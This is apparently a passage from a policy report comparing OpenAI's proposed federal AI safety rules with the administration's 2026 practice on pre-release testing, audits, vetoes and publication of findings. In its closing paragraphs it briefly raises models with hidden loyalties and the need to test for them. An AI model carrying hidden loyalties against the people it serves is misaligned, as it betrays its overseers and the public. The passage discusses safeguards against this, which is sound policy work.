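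OpenAI would accept several legal duties that many supporters of state control also want. Its proposal includes yearly independent audits, reports of serious incidents, security rules for unreleased weights and protection for employees who report dangers. It would also require federal testing of the most capable models before release, once the testing centre has enough staff and expertise. OpenAI published the proposal on June 2, before officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6, so the terms were not a response to that request.

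| Safeguard | OpenAI's proposal | Administration's practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing before release | Mandatory for the most capable models | Voluntary |
| Government veto | None, since the centre would only recommend changes | None on paper, but officials delayed GPT-5.6 |
| Deadline | Set by law, and the developer may launch if testing is late | 30 days before release to partners, with no limit on the partner stage |
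| Outside testers | Free to test before or alongside the government | Officials asked for British testers to wait, then reversed the request |
| Publication | The developer publishes the findings and its response | The testing framework is secret |

The proposal would also benefit OpenAI. It would override state laws on the same risks and stop federal agencies from using frontier models that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, which a large developer can more easily afford. The safeguards could still be useful, but Congress would need to check whether a smaller company could meet them.

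Protection against theft and tests for hidden loyalties are the easiest safeguards to defend, because they would help whether a company or a government ran the project. Critics of public ownership can accept them as rules for every developer. Supporters of a single project need them even more, since one theft or one disloyal model could compromise the whole project.

The sharpest disagreement is over who can stop a release. OpenAI would leave that decision with the developer, while Anthropic and the Center for American Progress accept letting the government block an unsafe model if a statute limits that power. The administration has avoided claiming a general veto, so it has not had to accept limits on one.
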